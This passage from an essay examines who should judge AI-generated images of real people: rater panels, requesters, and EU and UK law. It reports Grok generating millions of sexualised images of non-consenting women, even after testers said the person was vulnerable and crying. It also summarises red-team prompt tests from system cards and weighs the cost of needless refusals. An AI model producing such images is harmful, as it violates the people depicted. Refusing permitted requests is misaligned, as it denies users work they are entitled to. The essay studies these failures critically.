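Providers more often consult raters, and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how raters differ. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs, each a generated image and its prompt, taken from Adversarial Nibbler, a contest in which people looked for innocent-sounding prompts that led to harmful images. The researchers sorted the pairs into 450 that might show bias, 300 sexually explicit ones and 250 violent ones.

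DIVE recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, each defined by a combination of gender (two categories), age (three) and ethnicity (five). All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and each scored about 50 pairs from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). As a result, between 20 and 30 of the groups scored each pair, while a typical safety evaluation collects three to five ratings in total.

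The raters disagreed a great deal. Their agreement score was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The score is low partly because the researchers favoured pairs on which six earlier judges had split. Those judges were the contestant who submitted the image, who had called it unsafe, and five raters trained in safety policy. A random sample of generated images would include many that nobody thinks harmful, such as birthday cards and landscapes, so 0.24 applies to hard cases and not to all of a provider's traffic.

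Raters said how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table gives the average scores that Rastogi and colleagues report.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
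| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |

Groups differed modestly in their judgments. After controlling for topic and other characteristics, the researchers estimated a 57% probability that a Black rater would give a higher score for harm to self than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The probability for women compared with men was 55%. Age made almost no difference. On the question about other people, the probabilities for race and gender were closer to even, at 53% and 52%.

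Every group thought that other people would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. They may have overestimated the reaction, since men gave an average of 1.24 for harm to others, while women, who were more sensitive to harm than men, gave 1.08 for harm to themselves. One explanation is that raters pictured someone who would mind a lot, because the question was how harmful "any other people" would find the image. That question was still about other viewers, and nobody asked the raters how harmful the image would be to the person in it.

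### How far a group speaks for its members

If women and Black raters see more harm, a provider might think of letting them speak for depicted people from the same groups. This makes sense only if the members of a group agree with one another. To measure that, Rastogi and colleagues use a group association index, which divides agreement within a group by agreement between that group and everyone else:

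group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with outsiders

The index divides agreement within a group by agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had the highest index among the groups the researchers report, at about 1.38 (0.3259 ÷ 0.2353). East Asian raters aged 44 and over had an index of 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Women as a whole had an index of only 1.04.

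The index is a ratio, so it can be high even when agreement is low. Even young Black raters had an internal agreement of only about 0.33. One or two people from that group would be an unreliable guide to what the others think, and even less reliable on what a particular person thinks about a picture of herself. The categories are also broad. The group labelled East Asian, for instance, includes people who described themselves as Middle Eastern.

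*Just a strange pic* (2025), a second study of the same raters by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, tested whether women gave higher scores because they react more strongly to images of women. The researchers removed the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs and compared the scores again, but the difference between men and women hardly changed. The same happened with non-White raters when the researchers removed 200 pairs about race and nationality. Seeing their own group in the picture doesn't seem to explain why these raters score images differently. That weakens the case for treating a rater who shares the depicted person's gender or ethnicity as that person's representative.

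Diverse raters are still useful for finding stereotypes. Rastogi and colleagues compared the 637 raters with the policy-trained ones and with two automated safety classifiers. The policy-trained raters had called 24% of the pairs unsafe by majority vote. Both they and the classifiers missed many of the bias cases, as measured against the most common score in the larger group. The policy-trained raters missed fewer of the explicit and violent cases. The policy-trained raters and both classifiers all rated 307 of the 450 bias pairs safe, compared with 115 of the 300 explicit pairs.

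In simulated panels of five people, Black, South Asian and Latinx raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 bias pairs that panels of everyone else would have passed. This suggests that a provider should ask members of the minister's minority whether the hospital-bed picture repeats an old insult, since trained staff may overlook it.

The trained raters "missed" harm only if the larger group was right. For 366 of the 1,000 pairs, only one of the original six judges had called the image unsafe, so the trained raters were bound to look lax once a larger group found harm in some of them. The researchers also had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they can't tell whether training or demographics explains the misses.

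### Judging the prompt as well as the picture

Wang and colleagues analysed the raters' 5,372 optional comments. Raters had instructions to concentrate on the image, but many also judged the prompt. Some thought a prompt was racist and the picture harmless. Others thought the reverse, or blamed the model for turning a neutral prompt into a stereotype.

One image, generated from a prompt for red paint, shows a sleeping man covered in red. Twenty-eight raters marked it as violent, and several explained that without the prompt people would take the paint for blood. Another image shows a secretary sitting on a table. Nineteen raters marked it as sexual and 18 as a stereotype, and raters could choose both.

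These comments help show what viewers contribute, because the raters had more information than most viewers do. Someone who scrolls past the picture of the sleeping man doesn't see the prompt. If a provider wants to know whether the hospital-bed picture will pass for a photograph, it should show the picture to some people without the prompt. The prompt may help raters judge whether the request was malicious, since a rater who reads an instruction to put a woman in lingerie knows more than one who sees only the result. But it doesn't show whether the woman in the photograph wrote it.

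Raters also reacted to features that have little to do with harm. Some described a badly drawn face as disturbing, and one read the distortion as a sign of pain. Nudity tended to distract raters from other concerns, so a rater who noticed it might not mention a stereotype in the same image. As generators improve, distorted faces will become less common, and harm scores may fall for that reason alone. A panel could then rate a polished fake of the colleague as less harmful than a clumsy one, although she would have more reason to fear the polished one.

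### Raters who have been targets

Perhaps a provider could recruit raters who have suffered online abuse. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports the best test of this idea, though it covers written comments instead of images. The researchers asked 17,280 people in the United States to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and then asked whether they had been targeted by such comments or had seen others targeted.

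People who had been targets had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, compared with other people with the same characteristics. If someone who has never been a target has a 20% chance of calling a particular comment toxic, their odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.48 gives odds of 0.37, or a chance of about 27%, for a similar person who has been a target.

Having only witnessed abuse had the opposite effect and multiplied the odds by 0.78, which would lower the same 20% to about 16%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a lot of abuse may judge new comments against the worst they remember. If so, this is a concern for any provider that relies on full-time moderators, who see more of this material than almost anyone. The evidence is only suggestive, because people reported their experiences after rating the comments, and the rating task may have influenced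 how they remembered those experiences.

Being a target affects a rater's judgment, but it doesn't make the rater a reliable substitute for a depicted person. It had a smaller effect than considering religion very important, which multiplied the odds by 1.84. Kumar and colleagues also found no significant difference between men and women, unlike Rastogi and colleagues, so a pattern found with one kind of content may not hold for another. And a rater who has received abusive messages may never have been the subject of a sexual fake, and so may not know what that is like.

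Rating content as harmful is also different from wanting it removed. About 30% of Kumar's participants would have let a platform keep every comment they saw, and some of these participants had rated at least one comment extremely toxic. A provider that converts harm scores directly into refusals may therefore refuse requests that its raters would have allowed.

### What a panel can and can't judge

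Viewers are well placed to judge how an image comes across, including whether it passes for a photograph. They can also judge whether it degrades the person shown or repeats a stereotype, especially if the panel includes people who know the stereotype well. They will often disagree about degradation, but a provider can learn from the spread of their ratings as well as from the average.

Panelists can't see whether the person depicted consented, so they would give the lingerie picture the same score if the colleague had requested it herself. A provider could describe the circumstances to them, and they would probably condemn what the man did, as the public condemned the sexual videos in Kugler and Pace's study. But they would then be applying a moral rule to facts someone else had supplied.

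Strangers who look at the lingerie image also can't tell how it will affect her, because they don't know that she sits next to the man at work, how her family would react, or whether an earlier abuser is searching for her. She knows much of this, and although she can't foresee where the file will spread, she can probably still predict its effects better than they can.

DIVE doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers did not ask the people depicted. Most of the images probably don't show real people, since the example prompts describe types of people, such as a secretary, a cleric or a group of scientists, and generators can produce invented faces for them. The scores measure how viewers react to sexual, violent or stereotyped pictures in general, not whether an edited photograph of a real woman harms her, which the raters never considered.

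Asking people to imagine being depicted gets closer to the view of people who have been, and it is good evidence of what they would permit. A respondent who says that no partner may make a sexual video of her is the authority on that, at least for now. But her forecast of the consequences is weaker evidence than accounts from people who have lived through them. Someone who imagines a fake for a minute can predict embarrassment or anger more easily than years of checking her phone. No study has asked the same people before and after they were depicted, so the size and direction of the difference are unknown. Some people might expect to be devastated and then cope.

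Even when people answer about themselves, survey averages also can't show what a particular person wants. If 82% of respondents object to a partner's sexual video, that is a good reason to refuse such requests when the depicted person's wishes are unknown. She may be among the other 18%, but even then she hasn't agreed to this particular image.

A provider should therefore treat a panel's high harm scores differently from its low ones. If many viewers find an image degrading or mistake it for a photograph, that counts against it whatever the requester says. If they find nothing wrong with the lingerie picture, the provider learns that it doesn't shock strangers, but the colleague never complained that it did. Methods such as jury learning can give some raters' judgments more influence than others', but they can't add the judgment of someone who isn't in the pool.

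The way researchers recruit may also exclude people with direct experience. Rastogi and colleagues accepted only raters who had already opted in to studies with harmful content, and let them skip any image. Both precautions protect raters, but they probably also keep away some of the people whom such images have hurt most. McGlynn and colleagues reached such people by inviting them to describe what had happened to them, which doesn't require anyone to view and score fifty images.

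## How much weight should the requester's word carry?

The requester can explain why they want a picture, which a panel of strangers can't do. A person who asks for an image of two people embracing may want it for a wedding slideshow or to convince a husband that his wife is having an affair, and the picture would look the same either way. The requester is usually the only person the provider can ask before generating the image. Brigham and colleagues' survey showed that the purpose also matters to the people depicted.

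Requesters also have a claim to freedom of expression, which doesn't depend on what they know. People use pictures to joke, argue and criticise, and they don't normally need a company's approval. If a requester had to persuade a provider that the hospital-bed picture was worthwhile satire, the provider's staff would decide which criticisms of a minister people could illustrate. The requester could still draw the scene by hand, but most people can't draw a recognisable health minister.

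### The cost of needless refusals

Joanne Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, made a provider's case for trusting requesters in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. The post appeared in March 2025, the week ChatGPT gained GPT-4o's built-in image generator. Jang argued that employees of an AI company shouldn't be the arbiters of what people may create, partly because they are bad at predicting what people will create. After each launch, users found uses that the staff had never imagined, or that seemed obvious only in hindsight.

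OpenAI's staff often asked themselves whether people really needed better memes when the same memes could hurt someone. Jang also objected that this question undervalued small, everyday pleasures by requiring people to justify them against a hypothetical worst case. Refusing whenever in doubt looks safer than it is because nobody counts the jokes and ideas that never appear when a company is too cautious.

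OpenAI's model had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. Jang came to see these refusals as mistakes because they implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive. For the new generator, staff tried to distinguish requests that could do real harm from those that merely offended their own taste.

These examples don't show whose photograph the requester may edit. A man who wants to see how he would look ten kilos heavier is asking for something harmless. If he makes the same edit to a colleague's portrait and posts it in the office chat, he is mocking her, and he could word the two requests identically. Jang's argument shows that a blanket refusal is crude, but not that the requester can judge on behalf of the person in the picture. Jang made no such claim, and described stronger protections for minors and a list that let people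 opt out of being depicted. The argument about uncounted losses also applies to images that their subjects never discover.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, in testing, the video generator's safeguards against sexual content using a real person's likeness stopped 98.4% of the forbidden material and let through 97.6% of the acceptable material. Suppose a provider with equally good safeguards receives 100,000 requests, of which 3,000 are abusive. It stops 2,952 of the abusive requests and misses 48, but it also stops 2,328 of the 97,000 acceptable ones, so about 44% of its refusals are of acceptable requests. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI built the test from prompts by people trying to break the rules, and ordinary requests, such as one for a birthday card, are less likely to confuse a filter. The system cards for OpenAI's two 2026 image generators report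 no comparable figure, so outsiders can't tell how often those systems refuse acceptable requests.

### Assurances and admissions

The requester can relay someone else's consent but can't give it, however good his reasons are. If he says his colleague is happy for him to make a picture of her in lingerie, the provider usually can't ask her and has to decide whether to believe him.

A requester's claim to have consent is weak evidence if people without consent would make the same claim. A man whose girlfriend agreed to a picture would say so, but so might a man whose former girlfriend knows nothing about it. Suppose one in ten requesters has permission. If everyone ticks a box marked "I have consent", still only one in ten of those who ticked it has permission. The box helps the provider tell them apart only if some of the people without permission decline to tick it. It may still be worth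 having, because it states the rule and makes it harder for users to plead ignorance later.

A requester's admission that the person depicted has *not* agreed is much more informative than a claim that they have, because few people would invent a reason for the provider to refuse. A provider can therefore accept a requester's word when it counts against the request, and give it little weight when it counts in favour.

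### The Grok episode

One large provider gave neither kind of statement much weight. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) describes a feature on the social network X, whose owner xAI also makes the chatbot Grok, that let users edit any photograph on the platform without asking permission. According to The Independent, the feature launched on 29 December 2025 and could undress people, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions.

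The trend apparently began when adult content creators asked Grok to sexualise their own photographs as marketing, according to Copyleaks, an AI-detection software company cited in Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*. Copyleaks says other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not agreed. The wording of a request could stay the same even though the person making it no longer had the authority to permit the image.

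On 31 December Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and demand for Grok's images rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's public account in the nine days from then to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. One woman found such a picture of herself after Grok had published it. She demanded its deletion and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission."

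X responded in two stages while regulators in several countries opened investigations. It first limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, on 8 or 9 January depending on the report. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes the aim as preventing abuse by anonymous users. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) objected that the restriction appeared to treat non-consensual sexual images as a premium service. A payment record may help identify a requester after misuse, but it doesn't show whether the woman in the photograph agreed.

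On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. As announced, the rule gives no weight to the requester's word, so it also stops someone from editing her own holiday picture in this way. Conger and colleagues reported a week later that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found Grok still hosting such images. xAI removed the images WIRED found.

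### When requesters said there was no consent

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

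The longer version of the report, the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, says that in mid-January Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In late January Grok produced images for 29 of another 43 prompts. X and xAI did not answer questions about whether they had changed anything in between.

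One reporter told Grok that a male colleague was shy and would hate to see himself in a bikini, and that the picture was a joke to share around the office. Grok made the picture, and kept making sexualised images of him after the reporter claimed that he had seen them and was crying. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical prompt the reporters tried, so developers can evidently build a system that acts on such warnings.

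The reporters had invented these stories, and the people in the photographs were members of the team running the test. What the reporters told Grok about consent was therefore probably false, and no check of the prompt or photograph could have revealed that. Grok should still have refused, because a provider has to act on the information it has, and someone who falsely denies having consent has little reason to complain if the provider believes him. The test does not show how often real users get such images, because the reporters chose the prompts and few people with bad intentions would mention that their victim was crying.

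### How requesters described themselves

Fontana and colleagues studied what real users asked for by collecting just over two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X introduced both restrictions. Grok made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human annotator reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

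Of these conversations, 85.9% targeted one person, and 80.9% of the targets appeared to be women. The model classed 25.1% of the targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities, 22.7% as private individuals and 5.3% as politicians. These categories are unreliable because the model chose the right public role in only 52% of the cases that the researchers checked. They think the share of private individuals is more likely to be too low than too high.

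It is tempting to compare the 3.05% with the much larger shares from January, but the studies counted different things.

| Study | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | About 65% |
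| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, published on 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Images from 50,041 conversations, 19 February to 27 March | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% |

Conger and colleagues also reported the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures, and the 53% comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The January counts could include someone who put herself in swimwear, or an invented person. The restrictions may well have reduced the abuse, but the difference between 65% and 3% doesn't measure by how much. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the abuse became more or less common, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions.

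One annotator estimated how many of the 1,526 images lacked consent by looking at how each requester referred to the person in the picture. In 57 conversations the requester wrote as the person shown, and in the other 1,469 as someone other than that person. Leaving out the 57 reduces the share of conversations counted from 3.05% to 2.94%.

This wording is only a proxy for consent. A user who writes "me" may have uploaded a photograph of his neighbour, and one who writes "her" may be a photographer whose model asked for the edit, or a woman referring to her own picture in the third person. The researchers couldn't verify who was behind any account, so they couldn't establish consent in any individual case.

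The true share of images made without consent could therefore fall outside the range of 2.94% to 3.05%. It would be below 2.94% if some of the people whom requesters called "her" had agreed, and it could be above 3.05% if the AI model missed some abusive conversations. Still, third-person requests outnumbered first-person ones by about 26 to 1. The main conclusion would change only if many of those 1,469 requesters had permission, and nothing in the study suggests that they did.

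Pronouns are a more useful proxy for a researcher than for a provider. Users in early 2026 had little reason to adjust their pronouns for a study they didn't know about. But if a provider accepted "me" as proof of consent, anyone who wanted a forbidden image would have a reason to write it, and the word would be weaker evidence than it was in the study.

### What a provider can check

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how a provider can check a request without relying on the requester's honesty. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and an automated grader decided that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The check on the prompt detected 529 of these, and the check on the finished image detected 598. Together they detected 658, or 96.1%. The image check found 129 that the prompt check had missed, so a provider can't always tell from a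 requester's words what the picture will show.

The same card reports results for a mode in which the model reasons before it draws. In this mode, 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode, because OpenAI trained the model to turn a bad request into an acceptable one. The checks detected a smaller share of the rule-breaking images, 87.5%, but about 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes.

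The later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 includes a mixed category that covers fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, religious satire, and attempts to get around the rules. The system showed a forbidden image for 1.64% of the test prompts in that category, about three times the rate for sexual prompts. Pictures like the minister's may be harder to judge from the prompt and image alone, but the category is too varied to establish that.

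Neither card describes a check on whether the person in an uploaded photograph agreed. A provider that can't tell the colleague's own request from the man's has to choose which mistake to risk. Refusing all sexualised edits of real people is a real loss to adult creators who want to edit their own photographs. But they can usually take another photograph, while a woman whose image Grok has posted in a public thread can't make people forget it. Given how few of the requesters in the Grok study even presented themselves as the person shown, refusing is the better mistake for sexual images.

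For other images, the provider can act on the requester's word and limit the damage if he is lying. A requester who says the hospital-bed picture is satire should have little objection to a visible label. OpenAI put moving watermarks on many Sora videos, some including the name of the account that made the video, and it adds an invisible watermark to ChatGPT images. These measures neither depend on the requester's honesty nor prove it, and cropping a screenshot may remove a visible label.

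A requester's history is useful too. The 1,526 sexualised images in the Grok study came from 839 users. The 170 users who made more than one such request accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20.3%. A provider could stop a good deal of abuse by suspending repeat offenders. However, most of the 839 users had only one case each, and suspending users only after a second offence would not protect their victims.

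### Verified likeness in Sora

The most direct way to avoid relying on the requester is to let people register and control their own likeness. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it tried this by blocking videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo. Users recorded video and audio of themselves so that Sora could generate their face and voice. They then chose who could use this likeness, from only themselves to everyone on the app.

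OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes the controls Sora gave to people depicted in its videos. They could withdraw access to their likeness at any time and see every video that included it, even other people's unpublished drafts. They could then delete or report a video. This largely solved the problem that people are absent when someone else makes an image of them, at least for those who had signed up and checked the drafts.

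Permission to use someone's likeness still doesn't cover every scene. In the early version, people who opened their cameo to everyone had little control over what other users made it do. OpenAI later added preferences, and by March 2026 users of the feature, by then renamed "characters", could choose stricter settings that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. Sexual material remained off limits even with verified consent.

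That month OpenAI also began to accept uploaded photographs of other people based on the user's attestation. It restricted videos made this way more tightly than videos made with characters, which makes sense because only a registered likeness comes with the person's own permission. Under the launch rules, the man couldn't have used his colleague's beach photograph. After March he could have uploaded it by making a false statement, and only the limits on content would have protected her.

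A registry also burdens the people it is meant to protect, because they have to give the provider recordings of their face and voice. Many people with no interest in generated videos won't want to do that. They can ignore the feature and remain protected under an opt-in rule, but an opt-out rule may require them to hand over a recording just so that the provider can recognise them and refuse requests to depict them.

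Cameo is no longer available. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says that the Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026 and that outside developers' access was set to end on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products, so the closure is not evidence that verified likeness failed. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that the company intended to bring Sora back, but a revived Sora might not include Cameo.

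## What does the law let the depicted person decide before an image is made?

The man who wants the lingerie picture of his colleague has no reason to ask her first, and most image generators give her no way to refuse in advance. A law can require her consent before the image is generated, regardless of his reasons or a panel's verdict. Few laws do this completely, and most leave part of the decision to a judge or regulator, who may consider what a reasonable person would expect or whether the provider's filters were good enough.

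### The EU ban

Until recently, EU law had no specific rule against tools that digitally undress people, only what Euronews (2026) describes as a mix of rules on data protection, image rights, privacy and platform liability. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1)(ba) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent.

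That consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must be "for that generation or manipulation". The colleague agreed to let people see a photograph of herself on a beach. Yokota (2026) explains in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* that making a photograph public is not consent to a different, sexual image. Labelling the image fictional doesn't supply consent either.

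The ban relies on the depicted person's own judgment about whether to permit the image. She doesn't have to show that it would hurt her or that most people would object to it. Under one exception in the preamble to the European Union's regulation, medical professionals may generate such an image to diagnose or treat someone who can't consent, for instance in an emergency.

Article 5(1)(bb) separately bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It contains no consent condition. The only exception is for activities that national law permits, such as police work or testing a system's safeguards.

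### Who decides what counts as intimate

The law lets the depicted person decide whether to consent, but not which images need her consent. The preamble defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It excludes from the ban partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexually explicit activity. So the picture of the colleague in lingerie is outside the ban unless the lingerie is very revealing, even though she would refuse consent.

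While the law was still in draft, Seck and Maier (2026) warned in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that it didn't necessarily cover images of women in bikinis, though many of the Grok images that had prompted the proposal were of this kind. The final text has the same limit.

A fixed list of body parts also does not account for differences in what people consider intimate. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, quotes the researcher Silvia Semenzin on generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some of these women may experience as a serious violation of privacy. Australian law makes some allowance for religious attire, but the EU list makes none. But a provider can apply the list without knowing anything about the woman in the photograph.

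Viewers judge whether a picture is realistic, and a regulator or court has the final say. The face, voice or body has to seem credible, but the setting doesn't. The law would cover a convincing nude of the colleague set on the moon, but not a cartoon or a physically impossible body. The minister's hospital-bed picture is realistic but shows nothing intimate, so this law gives the minister no say over it.

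Article 5(1b) adds an exception for editing pictures that are already intimate. An edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of any intimate part nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. The preamble's examples are changing the background, adding a text heading and adjusting the brightness. A former partner could use these edits to change the background of a woman's real nude photograph to her office and write her name across the top. She would probably find the edited picture much worse than the original, but her opinion doesn't affect whether the exception applies. Other laws may still protect her.

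The exception probably doesn't cover putting the colleague's face on the body of an actor in an existing pornographic video. The result is a new realistic depiction of *her* in a sexual act, so the system has generated prohibited material, and according to the preamble the exception is for cases such as "mere enhancement". But read literally, the exception might cover this, since the video exposes no more than before. Face-swapping is common enough that the text should have settled the point.

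### What providers and users must do

The ban applies to a provider that designed its system to make the prohibited images, as with an undressing app. It also applies if the system has a different purpose but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An occasional prohibited image doesn't automatically make a general-purpose generator illegal.

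A provider whose system is meant for intimate images should have a reliable way to obtain the depicted person's consent and show that she gave it, rather than relying on the requester's word. Semenzin argues that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, since otherwise a victim has to prove that she didn't authorise an image already in circulation.

Seck and Maier point out that checking consent may involve verifying people's identity, which is risky for groups such as sex workers, who may have good reason not to give an app their legal name. A general-purpose provider can avoid this problem by refusing to make any intimate images of real people. The ban doesn't require it to make such an image for someone who consents, so the depicted person can in effect block an image but can't demand one.

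The conditions are different for users. Soares reports that the agreement bars them from intentionally creating such images, and the final text does prohibit using a system for that purpose, though it doesn't cover accidental results. But the rule applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. It therefore covers a photographer who generates nudes for a client, but not a man who generates them at home for himself. The ban affects him only by restricting what companies may offer him.

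National criminal law may cover the man instead, but EU law won't require it to. According to Seck and Maier, a directive that takes effect in 2027 will require countries to criminalise producing or altering sexual images of a person and then making them accessible to the public. If the man keeps the picture to himself, he hasn't made it accessible to the public, so the requirement doesn't cover him.

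### Fines and enforcement

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* states that companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of these for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €700 million, while the maker of an undressing app with a turnover of €3 million could pay at most €210,000.

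The smaller maximum matters because, as Shultz and colleagues found, most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. A €210,000 fine could still close a small business, but only if an authority can find the owner and collect the money. Shultz and colleagues also want the ban to cover the "gateway" pages that lead users to the tools, and the misuse of openly available models.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. The depicted person can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court, but she has to know which tool made the image, and she usually doesn't. In June only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the market, and Luxembourg's data-protection office told Soares it couldn't enforce the AI Act until a national law gave it the power.

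On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also used its separate powers over large platforms to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps on their services. App stores are often the main way people find these apps, so removing an app from a store protects every potential target, including people who will never learn that someone wanted a picture of them.

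### Creating an image as a crime

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, unless the creator reasonably believes the person consents. It also made it an offence to ask for such an image. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused wanted sexual gratification or meant to upset the person depicted.

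Under this test, there is no offence if the woman consented. If she didn't, a court considers whether the man believed she had consented and whether that belief was reasonable. He can't rely on a guess that she would be flattered, but he might have a defence if she had sent him a message that a sensible person would read as agreement. The EU standard for providers is stricter on this point because it requires explicit consent.

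The British definition of an intimate image is also broader, including breasts, buttocks and genitals covered only by underwear, so it can include the lingerie picture. Under this law the man may commit a crime even if he shows the picture to nobody, which is the case that divided the philosophers. Parliament made the woman's lack of consent enough for an offence without settling whether a secret picture harms her. The police are unlikely to hear about such a picture unless someone finds it on his phone or the provider reports him.

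Britain has also created offences for people who make or supply the tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) accompanies guidance for police, published on 15 October, on sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The images are called "purported" because they only appear to be intimate photographs of someone. The guidance is non-statutory, so it helps officers apply the offences but doesn't change them.

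A person can supply an undressing tool before anyone has chosen a target. There is no depicted person to consult yet, so the law has to judge the tool by its purpose or by what it does. This protects people who would never find out about an image of themselves, but it can't take account of the few who would have agreed to one.

### Data protection and privacy

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, brought a claim against xAI in July 2026 that tests how far data-protection and privacy law apply to image generation. These laws were not written for undressing tools, and whether they apply does not depend on a list of body parts.

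Data-protection law covers the processing of information about an identifiable person. If a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image generator to alter it, the generator is processing information about her. He may be exempt, because European and British law both exclude purely personal or household activities, but that exemption doesn't extend to the company that supplies the means of processing. The law can therefore apply to the provider when the image is generated, even if the picture is innocuous and nobody shares it.

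This doesn't give her a veto over every picture. As Pistilli and Trevelin note, European data-protection law has never made consent the only legal basis for using someone's data. A company may instead rely on its own or its users' legitimate interests, provided her interests and rights don't outweigh them. The company weighs these interests, along with any objection from her, before it processes the photograph. A regulator or court may later disagree with its assessment.

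The English law on misuse of private information treats the depicted person's view similarly. A judge considers whether a reasonable person in her position would expect privacy, then balances that expectation against freedom of expression. The expectation should be fairly easy to establish for a sexual image. The defendant could argue, as Benn's discussion of privacy suggests, that an invented body reveals nothing about the real one. But English courts have held that information can be private even if it is false, so this argument may fail.

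Regulators say data-protection law already applies. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that the joint statement discussed earlier represents 61 privacy authorities worldwide. Luxembourg's regulator lacked powers under the AI Act in June, but it could still act under data-protection law whenever a system processed personal data. Using data-protection law is slower and less predictable than using a specific ban, but it can cover the lingerie picture, which the ban leaves out.

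### The investigations of X

The Grok episode led regulators to use laws about platforms as well. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Two weeks later, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

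The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and X has to submit a special risk report on Grok's functions. The Commission also widened an investigation that began in December 2023 to include Grok's role in X's recommendations. It can impose measures if X doesn't make significant changes, or accept commitments from X to fix the problems.

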